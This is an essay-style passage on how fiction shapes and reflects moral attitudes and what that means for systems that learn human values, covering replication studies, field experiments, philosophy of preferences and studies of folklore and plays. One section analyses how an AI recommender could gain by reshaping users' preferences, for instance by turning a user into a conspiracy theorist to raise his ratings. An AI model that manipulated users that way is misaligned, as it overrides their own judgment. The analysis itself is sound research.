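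Nor do the averages show that audiences moved towards the truth. The researchers counted an effect as positive when people moved in the direction of the story's message. By that rule a drama that teaches people where to get a cancer test succeeds, and so does a story that convinces them that exercise weakens the heart. When the makers had their facts right, audiences sometimes learned something true. Where the message was moral, the experiments could show only that people agreed with it more than they otherwise would have. (Where researchers had made no prediction, the analysis recorded the size of the change whatever its direction, which raises the average somewhat.)

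### Reading fiction and reading minds

One line of research scores people's answers as right or wrong. In *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind* (2013), the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano tested whether literature makes people better at working out what others think and feel. An improvement would give some support to Nussbaum's claim that novels train perception. It would also be a reason to think that novelists portray minds accurately, since practice on inaccurate portrayals should not make anyone more accurate.

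Kidd and Castano's main measure was the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which participants look at 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes and choose which of four words describes what each person is thinking or feeling. In the first of five experiments, 86 people recruited online read either a short piece of literary fiction, by writers such as Chekhov, or a magazine article on a subject such as the history of the potato. The fiction readers got about two more photographs right. In later experiments, literary fiction also did better than popular fiction, which Kidd and Castano attributed to literary writers leaving more for the reader to work out about the characters.

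The result drew wide attention but has not held up well. In *Does Reading a Single Passage of Literary Fiction Really Improve Theory of Mind?*, Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues (2016) pooled three research groups' attempts to replicate it, with 792 participants, and found no benefit from reading a literary passage. Kidd and Castano replied that some of those participants had hardly read the texts. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015*, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from the two journals, with samples about five times as large on average. Thirteen replicated, but Kidd and Castano's first experiment was among the eight that did not.

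Reading fiction may still have a small general benefit. Lena Wimmer and colleagues (2024), whose team included the sceptic Gregory Currie, published two preregistered meta-analyses, with methods fixed in advance, in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*. Across experiments, reading fiction improved performance on a range of mental skills by about 0.14 standard deviations. People who had read more fiction over their lives also did somewhat better, with a correlation of about 0.16, though this may be because people who are good at understanding others enjoy novels more.

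Even a solid effect on the eyes test would be weak evidence about values. The correct answers are the words that the test's designers chose and a panel of judges mostly agreed on, so a high score means seeing faces as other people see them, which a con artist could do very well. The benefit to readers, 0.14 standard deviations, is also too small to support the inference that novelists are accurate, particularly since some of it may come from concentrating on any demanding text.

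### A radio drama in Rwanda

Field experiments test stories in the settings where people ordinarily encounter them. The best known, reported in psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck's *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), studied a radio soap opera in Rwanda, where radio stations had encouraged the killing during the 1994 genocide. A Dutch organisation began broadcasting the soap opera, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), in 2004. It follows two villages whose quarrel turns violent and a young couple in love, one from each village. Its writers wanted listeners to understand how prejudice leads to violence and to speak up against leaders who encourage it.

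Paluck matched a little over a dozen communities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to hear *Musekeweya*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. For a year, groups of neighbours gathered to listen to recordings, much as Rwandans often listened to the radio. Because the comparison groups also met and listened to a drama, the meetings cannot explain the differences between the groups at the end.

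The drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs about the causes of violence or the dangers of marrying outside one's group, but it changed what they thought people did and ought to do. Listeners to *Musekeweya* were less likely to say they advised their children to marry only within their own group, and less likely to think that someone who disagrees should keep quiet. It also changed their behaviour. At the end, each group received a stereo and cassettes to share. The health listeners tended to hand them to a local official, while the *Musekeweya* listeners argued more and were more inclined to manage them together.

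This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in the table, where beliefs and attitudes moved and perceived norms hardly did. Only eight of the studies that Rahmani and colleagues analysed measured norms, so the average for norms could easily be wrong. Some of the effect in Rwanda may also have come from people listening together. Villagers could hear their neighbours laugh at the bad leader and cheer the couple, and so learn what they would tolerate, whereas a student who watches a film alone in a laboratory learns nothing about her neighbours.

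The experiment is a problem for any learner that treats preferences and norms as interchangeable. Such a learner would have concluded from a survey of personal beliefs that the drama had failed, and from a record of how the groups shared their cassettes that it had changed their convictions. Beliefs about norms, unlike beliefs about most facts, can also make themselves true. If everyone in a village comes to believe that their neighbours accept mixed marriages, such marriages become easier, and the belief may become true even if it was false when the drama first spread it.

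### Soap operas, a silent film and the people who saw them

In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) used the spread of the television network Globo across Brazil as a natural experiment. Globo dominated the market for soap operas and reached different parts of the country in different years. Brazilian women had about six children each in 1960 and fewer than three by 1991. In the 115 Globo soap operas the economists coded, 72% of the leading female characters aged fifty or under had no children, and another 21% had only one.

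The researchers compared each area with itself before and after Globo arrived, and with areas that Globo had not yet reached. Once an area had the signal, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about 5%, and by more among poorer women. Births did not begin to fall before the signal came, which suggests that Globo had not simply expanded first into places where families were already shrinking. A rival network that showed mostly imported programmes had no such effect, so television in general was probably not the cause. Parents in areas with the signal were certainly watching, since they were much more likely to give their babies the names of characters in that year's soap operas.

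The fall in births is consistent with two explanations, and these data can't distinguish between them. Some women may have come to want fewer children. Others may have already wanted fewer and learned from the soap operas that a small family was respectable, which would be a change in a perceived norm, as in Rwanda.

The Brazilian case also shows how fiction can become more accurate after the fact. When the first of these soap operas aired, their childless heroines were a very poor guide to how Brazilian women lived, and were probably childless because plots are easier to write without young children. As births fell, the gap between the soap operas and real life narrowed. A learner that compared the soap operas with statistics from twenty years later would overestimate how well the writers understood their audience, since part of the match came from viewers who had followed the heroines'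 example.

D. W. Griffith's film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) had much worse effects. It was the first American blockbuster, and it presents the Ku Klux Klan as heroes who rescue the white South from violent black men after the Civil War. The film travelled from place to place for five years, so the economist Desmond Ang could compare counties in the months just before and after it arrived (*The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate*, 2023). Lynchings and race riots rose about fivefold in the month after a screening.

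The long-term effects are harder to establish, because promoters may have taken the film to places that were already hostile to black people. Ang therefore compared counties that had a suitable theatre before the film existed, which were more likely to receive it, with counties that did not. He estimates that the film increased support for the revived Klan in the 1920s. Counties that showed it still had more hate crimes and hate groups a century later. The method assumes that theatres had no other connection with the Klan's recruitment, which is questionable because towns with theatres were also better places to recruit. The finding that violence rose suddenly just after the film arrived does not depend on that assumption.

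*The Birth of a Nation* is the clearest case of a story that misled its audience about history and, on almost anyone's view, about morality. It also shows that a story's effect on conduct need not come from a change in values. Some men may have left with a hatred they had not felt before, but others may have already felt it and learned from the cheering crowd how many of their neighbours did too.

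### Attitudes that come from the stories they seem to confirm

Suppose that 40% of a population approves of some practice, and a popular television series then presents it favourably to everyone. If the series has the average effect that Rahmani and colleagues found, approval rises to about 49%. With their smaller average for field experiments, it rises to about 44%. A learner that watches the series and then reads a survey will find two sources that seem to agree. But the survey partly repeats the series, in the same way that a copied ending repeats an earlier story, and the learner should not count it at full strength. (Whether people's values are the ones behind the 40% or the 49% is a further question, which no experiment can settle.)

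Asking people who have not seen a series is of limited help in judging its influence, because people choose their stories. *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias* tested whether people's preference for texts that agree with them is stronger when the text is a story. One experiment found that it was and another did not, though the pooled results suggest a stronger preference. Viewers of a series may therefore have approved of a practice it shows before they watched it. Laboratory experiments avoid this self-selection by deciding who sees what, but for the same reason they cannot show how much stories influence people who are free to switch them off.

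A learner with access to dates could use the economists' method. If approval rose in each region just after the series arrived, the series probably contributed to the rise. If approval was already high before the series arrived, the writers were probably following their audience, and the series is better evidence of what people valued independently of it. This comparison requires a series that reached different places at different times, as happened in the Brazilian study. Streaming services now release many programmes everywhere on the same day, so the method can't be used for them.

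### What absorbed readers let pass

Readers who are more absorbed in a story also notice fewer false notes in it. In their second experiment, Green and Brock asked 69 students to go back over "Murder at the Mall" and circle any "Pinocchios", meaning anything that rang false. The more absorbed readers circled about four passages on average, and the less absorbed ones more than ten. People who generally enjoy thinking hard circled no more than others. Absorbed readers seem not to question a story as they read, even when they are capable of doing so.

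Here too the causation could run the other way, since a reader who keeps noticing mistakes will find it hard to stay absorbed. Melanie Green's later study of 152 students, *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, found that more absorbed readers thought the story more realistic, which fits either explanation. For a learner that uses readers' reactions, the direction matters less than the association, because the readers who love a book, and who presumably write most of its enthusiastic reviews, object to the least in it.

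This finding weakens the argument that a novel must be roughly true to life because millions of readers would have noticed if it weren't. Jones allowed that readers can check a novel against their own experience. But the students in Ohio had the text and were told to look for errors, and the absorbed ones still found fewer. Popular books are likely to be absorbing, so a large readership may mean less checking per reader. The same problem affects readers' ratings of realism.

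Absorption also makes it harder to learn from what readers accept. In the earlier invented example, 80% of readers who condemn a practice reject a realistic novel's praise of it, as do 10% of readers who have nothing against it. Suppose absorption reduces both figures in the proportion that Green and Brock found for false notes, to about 31% and 4%. A rejection is as informative as before, with a likelihood ratio of 8, but an acceptance now favours the view that the reader has nothing against the practice by only 1.4 to 1, down from 4.5 to 1. Green and Brock measured a different kind of objection, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the asymmetry would remain with any similar reduction.

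There is only weak evidence that a designer could correct readers by giving them a second story with the opposite message and seeing which attitude survives. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to counter misinformation, accepts that immersion makes people less able and less willing to produce counterarguments, but finds the research on correcting false beliefs with stories inconclusive. Even if the second story changed readers' attitudes, it might do so by absorbing them as the first did. The learner would find out more by asking readers some weeks later to argue for and against what each story praised, because they would have to produce the objections they did not want to make while reading.

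## Whether attitudes formed by fiction should count

A learner may know that a television series raised approval of a practice from 40% to 49%, as in the invented example, but it still has to decide whether the new approval should count. If its only task is to describe a community's norms, it can ignore the question. The Rwandan listeners really did come to think that dissenters should speak up, whatever had persuaded them. But a system that acts on people's behalf has to choose between serving the attitudes they have and serving some corrected version of those attitudes.

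### Present wants and better-informed ones

The simplest policy is to give every current preference full weight, whatever produced it. A woman who took up sailing after reading sea stories wants to sail, and an assistant that discounted her wish because it came from fiction would be patronising. Most people's wants have accidental origins, such as a neighbour, an older brother or an advertisement. The policy also gives a powerful system no excuse for overruling anyone.

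People can want things that will do them no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, who doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Emma Bovary, who got her idea of love from romances, made a similar mistake. The most influential desire-based theories of well-being therefore base what is good for a person on what she would want if she were better informed.

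In his 1986 article *Moral Realism*, the American philosopher Peter Railton imagines a person, A, and A+, the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation, and with no faults of reasoning. For Railton, what is good for A is what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's place. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

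Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, tested desires one at a time. He called a desire rational if it survives when the person reflects on where it came from and distinguishes its object from similar things. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* lists four sources of desires that might not survive: false beliefs, advertising or cultural bias in place of experience, untypical examples, and severe childhood deprivation. Fiction can supply the first three. The absorbed readers of "Murder at the Mall" were more willing to restrict psychiatric patients after reading about one stabbing, much as someone bitten once may come to fear all dogs. If they became less willing after learning how rarely such patients attack strangers, Brandt and Railton would discount the attitude the story had produced. Readers of the story about the starving boy and his dog came to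 value loyalty more, and it isn't obvious that any statistic would reverse that.

Working out what full information would do to an attitude is harder than these examples suggest. Piper doubts that reflecting on a desire's origin would remove it, since a man who longs for wealth because he grew up poor may look back on the poverty and congratulate himself. Railton suggests extrapolating from small changes in belief to complete knowledge, but admits that this works only if the order in which a person learns things makes no difference in the end, which he calls a big "if". Fiction is a reason to worry that order does matter, since Hanson's complaint about *Three Worlds Collide* was that a writer can shift moral beliefs by choosing which dilemma comes first. Zhuang (2025) argues that the account also has trouble with things people want for their own sake. If Lonnie knew the facts about milk,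 he would know how to feel better, but it is less clear why an all-knowing Lonnie's views about friendship should have any authority over the ordinary one. Zhuang thinks that attempts to explain this are circular.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires create value should correct them at all. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Sobel replies that information ensures that a desire is about the thing as it really is. Someone who wants to find out a person's favourite ice cream will make sure she hasn't just brushed her teeth, without supposing that there is a correct flavour. By this standard, a novel about nursing improves a student's preferences if it conveys what night shifts are like, and makes them worse if it leaves her wanting a version of the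 job that doesn't exist.

### What people would endorse on reflection

People may also know all the relevant facts and still wish they wanted something else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent system should do what humanity would wish if we knew more, thought faster, had "grown up farther together" and were more like the people we wish we were. The system would act only where the resulting wishes largely agree.

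In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of what Fred wants, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. The celestial beings are a myth of Fred's people, but Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred will keep growing after he learns this. Yudkowsky therefore counts the wish, even though it came from a myth.

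Yudkowsky also says that the extrapolation should use only the desires the person would want it to use. People could then keep some attitudes they got from stories and exclude others. A man who notices that he picked up his contempt for some group from films might ask the system to leave it out, while a doctor who chose medicine because of a novel would probably want her vocation kept in.

Nobody knows how to do such an extrapolation, and Yudkowsky did not trust people to try it on one another. He thought a human helper should go only as far as a friend would readily agree to. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the proposal only to builders who are extremely confident they can give an AI a complicated goal. The extrapolation also has to start from people who exist now, and some of them got their idea of who they wish they were from a book.

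### No earlier set of values to recover

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that people understand their own lives as stories, and that children learn from stories what a parent, a son or a king is supposed to do. If he is right, a learner that tried to subtract the influence of stories from someone's values would leave little of the person who holds them, rather than uncover a purer set of values.

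The American philosopher Richard Rorty, who held a similar view, opened his 1993 lecture *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality* with reports from Bosnia of guards who no longer saw their prisoners as human. According to Fernandes's *Richard Rorty On Rights*, Rorty argued that we cannot justify human rights, that reason is useless for promoting them, and that we should put our energy into "sentimental education", or getting people to feel for strangers. Eurozine's *Rorty and the democratic power of the novel* quotes his view that people come to see others as "one of us" through detailed description, in journalism, comic books and especially novels.

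Stories can also teach people whom to leave out. *The Birth of a Nation* encouraged white northerners and white southerners to see each other as "one of us", at the expense of black Americans. Rorty wanted the group to grow, but he had given up on justifying human rights, so he had no neutral argument to offer an audience that preferred a smaller group. MacIntyre's point is also compatible with criticising particular attitudes. Even if nobody formed any values before hearing stories, a learner can compare what a person thought before and after one television series, and the person can reject what the series taught her using what she learned elsewhere.

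### Filtering preferences by what they are for

Some preferences seem to deserve no weight wherever they came from. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, observes that a theory that counts only satisfaction cannot distinguish between a starving man's benefit from eating and his benefit from indulging his sadism. The usual remedy is to give other people rights that protect them from him. Goodin thinks we should first try to launder the preferences, which means removing the objectionable ones before adding up the rest. He thinks theorists hesitate to do this because they treat a preference as just a ranking and never ask what lies behind it.

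*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) considers laundering several kinds of preference, including antisocial ones and "external" ones, which concern how other people fare or behave. Many of the attitudes that researchers changed with stories were external, such as opinions about restricting psychiatric patients or about whom one's neighbours should marry.

Preference laundering, which excludes objectionable preferences before counting the rest, does not require knowing whether an attitude came from fiction. It would exclude sadism even if it were innate and keep kindness even if someone learned it from a sitcom. The danger is that the result depends on who decides what to exclude. A slaveholder making that decision in 1852 would have excluded the sympathy for people escaping slavery that readers had just acquired from *Uncle Tom's Cabin*.

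### When an origin undermines an attitude

Many people still feel that it should matter where an attitude came from. Philosophers call an argument from a belief's origin to its unreliability a debunking argument. In the usual form, which Guy Kahane set out in 2011, one premise is that some process explains why a person holds the belief, and the other is that this process does not track the truth about the matter. The argument needs both premises, because every belief has some cause and having one does not make a belief unreliable. If the process would have been just as likely to produce the attitude if the attitude were mistaken, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the fact that someone holds the attitude is no evidence that it is correct, though it may still be correct.

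The argument therefore applies only to attitudes that can be correct or incorrect. If a sailor knows what sailing is like, nobody can debunk her taste for it, because there is no further fact for her to have missed. But whether an attitude to slavery is correct depends on what enslaved people feel and on whether it is wrong to treat people that way.

*Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *The Birth of a Nation* moved their audiences by similar means. In Stowe's novel, Eliza carries her small son across the broken ice of the Ohio River to escape a slave trader. In Griffith's film, a young white woman jumps off a cliff to escape a black man who is chasing her. Both make the audience fear for a hunted woman and hate her pursuer. The film was based on *The Clansman*, a novel by Thomas Dixon, who took up fiction in anger after seeing a stage version of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*.

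If we describe the process as "melodrama about a hunted woman", it works as well for a bad cause as for a good one, and the debunking argument defeats both attitudes. A narrower description separates them. Stowe's readers could compare her novel with the testimony of people who had escaped from slavery, such as Frederick Douglass, and in 1853 she published a volume of documents to support it. If enslaved mothers had not minded losing their children, this testimony would have counted against her. Griffith's film depended on the false claim that the Ku Klux Klan had protected white women from a real danger. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People campaigned against the film from the start, yet audiences cheered and, as Ang found, lynchings rose after screenings. This process was insensitive to the truth, since the film produced hatred even though its supporting claim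 was false.

Deciding how narrowly to describe the process that formed an attitude is an instance of the generality problem in the theory of knowledge, and the choice affects how a learner should treat individual readers. Someone who wept over Eliza in *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and never looked at testimony from enslaved people would have wept just as much over a novel that misrepresented slavery. Her attitude was right partly by luck, whereas her neighbour had also read Douglass and could check the novel against his account. Fictional origin alone therefore cannot settle whether an attitude should count, since a learner would have to discount the two women's opinions differently even though they read the same novel and reached the same conclusion.

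Testimony can confirm that enslaved mothers suffered, but it cannot prove that their suffering matters as much as anyone's. However, a learner that counts the preferences of everyone affected depends much less on what readers of Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* thought. Enslaved people wanted to be free long before the novel was published in 1852, and that preference did not come from fiction.

### When the learner also supplies the stories

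Railton warned that even asking people about their preferences tends to change those preferences, and that anyone who measures preferences needs a theory of how measuring changes them. The change could be much larger if the system that infers people's values also chooses or writes what they read and watch.

Russell raised this problem about recommender systems in his book *Human Compatible*. In 80,000 Hours' summary of the book, the host Robert Wiblin explains that a video site's algorithm is typically designed to increase viewing time. It can do so by finding videos that suit viewers' tastes or by changing the viewers. Viewers with strong political opinions are easier to predict, so an algorithm can increase viewing time by making opinions stronger, whichever side they favour. This is mainly an argument about incentives, and Wiblin says we cannot be sure how much harm the algorithms have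 done.

If a service treats each change in its viewers' attitudes as a discovery about them, small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose it sees 49% approval after the first series, takes this as demand, and releases a second and a third with the same message. If each series had the average effect that Rahmani and colleagues found, and the effects added up in full, approval would rise from 40% to about 68%. With the smaller average effect from field experiments, it would reach about 53%. After each series, a survey would seem to confirm that the service understood its viewers.

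*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem mathematically. Standard models give a person one fixed reward function. In this paper's model, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and which the system's actions can change.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently rates being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further theory at 100. Over three steps, leaving him alone totals 30, while converting him totals 100 (−100 + 100 + 100). A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start. Over two steps, it would leave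 him alone, because that totals 20 and converting him totals 0.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgment such a system should serve, and found a weakness in every one.

| Whose judgment the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
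| The person at the start | The person stays stuck with old values, or gets a life she comes to hate |
| The person as she would have developed without the system | The system cannot help her improve on that course, and may still influence her badly |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The system can do very little |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays |
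| One privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version she could become, none of which may end up worse off than without the system | Often the system may do nothing at all |

They place Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition among the privileged versions. The examples are deliberately simple and contain no data about real people, so they prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would.

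Another of their examples has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is slumped on the couch, scrolling through her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. If it does anyway, she becomes energetic and is glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of the trainer but not of the system that converted Bob, yet a program given only the scores could not distinguish the two cases. The two melodramas present the same problem. A reader who comes to hate slavery and a viewer who comes to admire the Klan may both have disliked the idea of changing beforehand and endorsed the change afterwards. To tell them apart, the program would need information about which claims each work relied on and whether they were true.

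Measuring attitudes again later does not solve the problem, because Bob the conspiracy theorist will sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories. A service could instead compare its users with a randomly chosen group whose stories it does not select. That would show how much it had changed its users' attitudes, but not whether it should have. The last rule in the table would permit a change only if no version of the user was worse off by her own judgment. It would stop the service from converting Bob, but also from recommending *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to a reader who approved of slavery, if the novel was likely to change his mind.

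## Comparing stories with what people say and do

A learner that has settled which attitudes should count can still misread them in stories. Researchers can check its readings by comparing the content of stories with a separate measure of the people who tell them, such as a survey, a game played for food or a police record. Economists, anthropologists and literary scholars have made such comparisons with folk tales, plays, novels and television. The researchers didn't assign stories to people, so a match may mean that the stories reflected people's values, shaped them, or shared a common cause with them. A learner doesn't always need to know which explanation is right. If communities that tell tales in which cheats suffer also reliably disapprove of cheating, such tales are useful evidence about a community that nobody has surveyed.

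### Tricksters and trust

The widest comparison of this kind is *Folklore* (2021), by the economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue. They used a catalogue by Yuri Berezkin, a Russian anthropologist who spent decades reading published collections of oral tales and noting which motifs each people had. A motif is an episode or image found in the tales of several peoples, such as an animal losing its tail by fishing with it through the ice. The catalogue covers 2,564 motifs and 958 groups.

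Michalopoulos and Xue first confirmed that the motifs fitted what scholars already knew about each group's surroundings and way of life. They then had people read the motifs about tricksters and judge whether the trickster profits or suffers. Groups whose tricksters more often suffer are more trusting and more prosperous today. They also looked at whether characters who enter a contest or take up a challenge end up better or worse off. Groups whose tales tend to show challenges doing harm are more averse to risk and less entrepreneurial today. In groups whose tales show dominant men and submissive women, women have held lower positions in the community, both in the past and now.

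The same patterns appear among the children of immigrants, who live under one country's laws but whose ancestors told different tales. Honest courts in the ancestral country therefore cannot fully explain why its people trust one another. But immigrant parents pass on much more than folklore, and the tales may just be the part of that inheritance that people wrote down.

The main weakness is that missionaries, colonial officials and ethnographers collected most of the tales, and they visited some peoples far more than others. Michalopoulos and Xue allowed for how much had been published on each group, but they could not recover tales that missionaries thought unfit to print. The catalogue also records whether a people has a motif, which is weak evidence of how often anyone tells it. Neighbouring peoples borrow tales, so the 958 groups provide far fewer than 958 independent pieces of evidence.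 The people who judged whether a trickster suffers were modern readers working from short summaries, and they may have missed that the original audience was laughing along with him.

Still, the result on trust resembles the invented case of the liar who comes to a bad end, except that it draws on real societies instead of assumed probabilities. The result also depends on how the tale treats the cheat. A program that only counted deceptions would find many in both tales that condemn deceit and tales that present it as fun.

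### Stories and rice in the Philippines

A catalogue summarizes each tale in a line or two, but an anthropologist in the field can ask for the whole story and then observe how the listeners behave. Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017) did both for *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, a study of the Agta, who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering in the northern Philippines. Three elders told the researchers four stories over three nights, choosing ones they normally tell to children and each other.

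| Story | What happens | Norms the researchers found in it |
|---|---|---|
| The sun and the moon | The male sun and the female moon fight over who lights the sky, prove equally strong, and agree to take day and night | Equality and cooperation between the sexes |
| The wild pig and the seacow | Two friends love racing; the seacow injures its legs, so the pig carries it to the sea, where they can race again | Friendship, cooperation |
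| The monkey and the giant | A monkey and his friends lure a murderous giant into a cave full of bees and ants; the friends praise the monkey, then remind him that an eagle could still eat him | Cooperation, social equality |
| The winged ant | An ant with wings looks for friends among the birds and insects that fly, is turned away, and comes home to a welcome from the other ants | Social equality, belonging to the group |

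Someone who only counted the acts in these stories would find a fight, an injury, a killing and several snubs. The norms come from how each story resolves its trouble, but the researchers chose the labels, and another reader could take the giant's death as a lesson that cleverness beats strength. To look beyond the Agta, the researchers coded 89 stories from seven foraging societies and classed about 70% as about social behaviour, meaning that the story prescribes a norm or tells people what to expect of each other.

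To measure conduct, the researchers had 290 adults in 18 camps play a game. Each player saw photographs of up to ten camp-mates and received one token per photograph. A token was worth 125 grams of rice, roughly a meal, and the player decided in private whether to keep it or give it to somebody in the pictures. Players kept 62.6% of their tokens on average. The researchers had also asked the Agta to name the best storytellers in their own camp. In camps where the average person's share of possible nominations was one percentage point higher, players gave away about 2.2 percentage points more of their rice.

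When asked whom they would most like to live with, the Agta also favoured skilled storytellers. Their odds of choosing a skilled storyteller were nearly twice those of choosing an unskilled one, after adjustment for kinship and other skills. A reputation as a good fisher raised the odds by only half.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the causation is uncertain, since a friendly camp may share more rice and also tell more stories. For value learning there is a bigger gap. The study does not connect what the admired storytellers told in each camp with how much people gave there. It therefore ties sharing to the presence of good storytellers, while the link between sharing and the content of the stories rests on four tales and the researchers' interpretation. The game is also a warning against reading the tales as a description of conduct. A learner that had heard only about the pig carrying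 his friend to the sea would probably not have guessed that players would keep almost two-thirds of the rice. (The Agta share food extensively in daily life, so the game may make them look less generous than they are.)

### Plays before two revolutions

Researchers can't run experiments on people who lived centuries ago. In *The rise of prosociality in fiction preceded democratic revolutions in Early Modern Europe* (2020), Mauricio Martins and Nicolas Baumard instead tried to measure their attitudes by counting words in plays. In both England and France, words about cooperation became more common relative to words about dominance. This shift sped up before the English Civil War of 1642 and again before the French Revolution of 1789, and it tended to follow growth in income per head.

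Choosing the words is harder than it sounds. Martins and Baumard (2022), in *How to Develop Reliable Instruments to Measure the Cultural Evolution of Preferences*, explain that psychologists validated the standard word lists by giving personality tests to living writers. Those lists also miss how people used to talk. Early modern writers expressed anger with "spleen", which the modern list leaves out, while "might" looks like a word for strength but in the plays is usually just a verb. Their remedy is to start from a few obvious words, such as "care" and "support" for prosocial attitudes, and let a program find others that appear in similar contexts in texts of the period. They then compare the count for cooperation, A, with the count for dominance, B:

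score = (A − B) ÷ (A + B)

A play with 30 words of the first kind and 20 of the second scores 0.2. Comparing the two counts matters because a fashion for emotional language could raise both.

They also check whether different word lists for the same attitude rise and fall together, and whether the scores differ between kinds of play that ought to differ, such as tragedies and comedies. These are sensible checks on whether the words measure something consistent in the plays, but they can't establish that playgoers were becoming more cooperative. Word counts also leave out who is speaking and whether to believe him. In *Othello*, "honest" and "honesty" occur some fifty times, very often about Iago, who is lying to everybody. A list that included those words would give the play a high score for trust.

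The sample also has gaps. In England a court official licensed plays and cut what he disliked, and Parliament closed the theatres in 1642, just as the country underwent the political change that the words were supposed to foreshadow. Only plays that someone kept or printed survive. And if theatres began to attract a different audience, the language could change without anyone changing their mind.

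*Reproductive Strategies and Romantic Love in Early Modern Europe*, which examines 847 plays from 1550 to 1800, openly assumes that tenderness matters in fiction about as much as it matters to the audience. It cites research in which people who were more interested in romantic fiction were also more likely to be in a relationship, to feel close to their partners and to hold romantic beliefs. This is decent evidence that people choose stories that suit them, but much weaker evidence about a whole country over 250 years, because the makeup of theatre audiences may have changed. In the French plays, the link between love and national income weakens after adjustment for author and period.

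The ENS's *Why is our love for love growing?* (2022) reports a similar trend in a broader collection, a database of literary fiction from 19 regions and 3,800 years. Love becomes more important in places as different as China, Persia and India, and the rise is associated with economic development. It is unlikely that every region's archives lost the same kind of story by chance. But wealth also creates readers with the leisure for love stories and pays for more copies, which improves the stories' chances of surviving.

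### Heroes and villains in Victorian novels

Word counts don't distinguish a hero's wishes from a villain's. *Portrayal of Personality in Victorian Novels* (Johnson, Carroll and colleagues, 2011) focuses on that difference. Through a website, 519 scholars and students of nineteenth-century British literature rated 435 characters from 143 canonical novels. They described each character's goals, success in reaching them and taste in partners, and rated the character's personality on the five broad traits that most personality psychologists use. They also classified characters as protagonists, antagonists or minor figures.

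*Hierarchy in the Library* (2008), by the same four researchers, used the same ratings and found that antagonists stood out for wanting wealth, power and prestige for themselves. Protagonists were more cooperative and cared more about other people. The researchers link this difference to the way small foraging bands restrain anyone who tries to dominate, much as the monkey's friends did in the Agta story.

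The 2011 paper then compares the characters with what psychologists know about real people. The two match well, except that Victorian authors exaggerate the importance of agreeableness, the trait that covers kindness, trust and willingness to cooperate. In the novels, the trait helps to separate the characters we should like from those we should not, though disagreeable people in real life include many harmless grumblers and some admirable people. The exaggeration makes the novels a less accurate portrait of Victorian personalities but probably a clearer guide to what Victorian readers admired.

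This conclusion is only probable because the study has no Victorian survey to compare with. Its raters lived more than a century later and had studied the books, so they may have repeated what their teachers said about Heathcliff. The novels were also canonical, which means they were selected by later critics and professors, who may have favored books with generous heroines. A better test would use forgotten bestsellers, rated by people who had never taken a literature course.

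Even if the sorting is Victorian, readers' reasons for enjoying it are open to dispute. Johnson and colleagues think the novels encourage cooperative impulses. *Data On Fictional Lies*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, proposes that fiction serves to reassure our associates that we will be nice. On that view, a reader who weeps over Dorothea Brooke is showing others that she is good herself. Both accounts make the novels evidence of a norm, since admiring a trait reassures other people only if they approve of it. The accounts differ in what they imply about conduct, because people can show admiration for a virtue without practising it.

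### Counting violence on television

George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, led the best-known attempt to count what stories depict. From 1967, his team recorded sample weeks of American network drama and coded every act of violence. Prime-time programmes averaged about five violent acts an hour, and weekend children's programmes around twenty. In a typical week, more than half of the leading characters were involved in violence. By comparison, the FBI recorded about 488 violent crimes per 100,000 Americans in all of 1975.

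The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Gerbner's coders included cartoon characters hitting each other and many real assaults never reach the police. But no plausible correction would close a gap of that size, which exists because programs like detective series need a crime each week. Other kinds of fiction may exaggerate less. In a large sample of writing by American women, novels for adults used words for violent death no more often than the women's private letters did.

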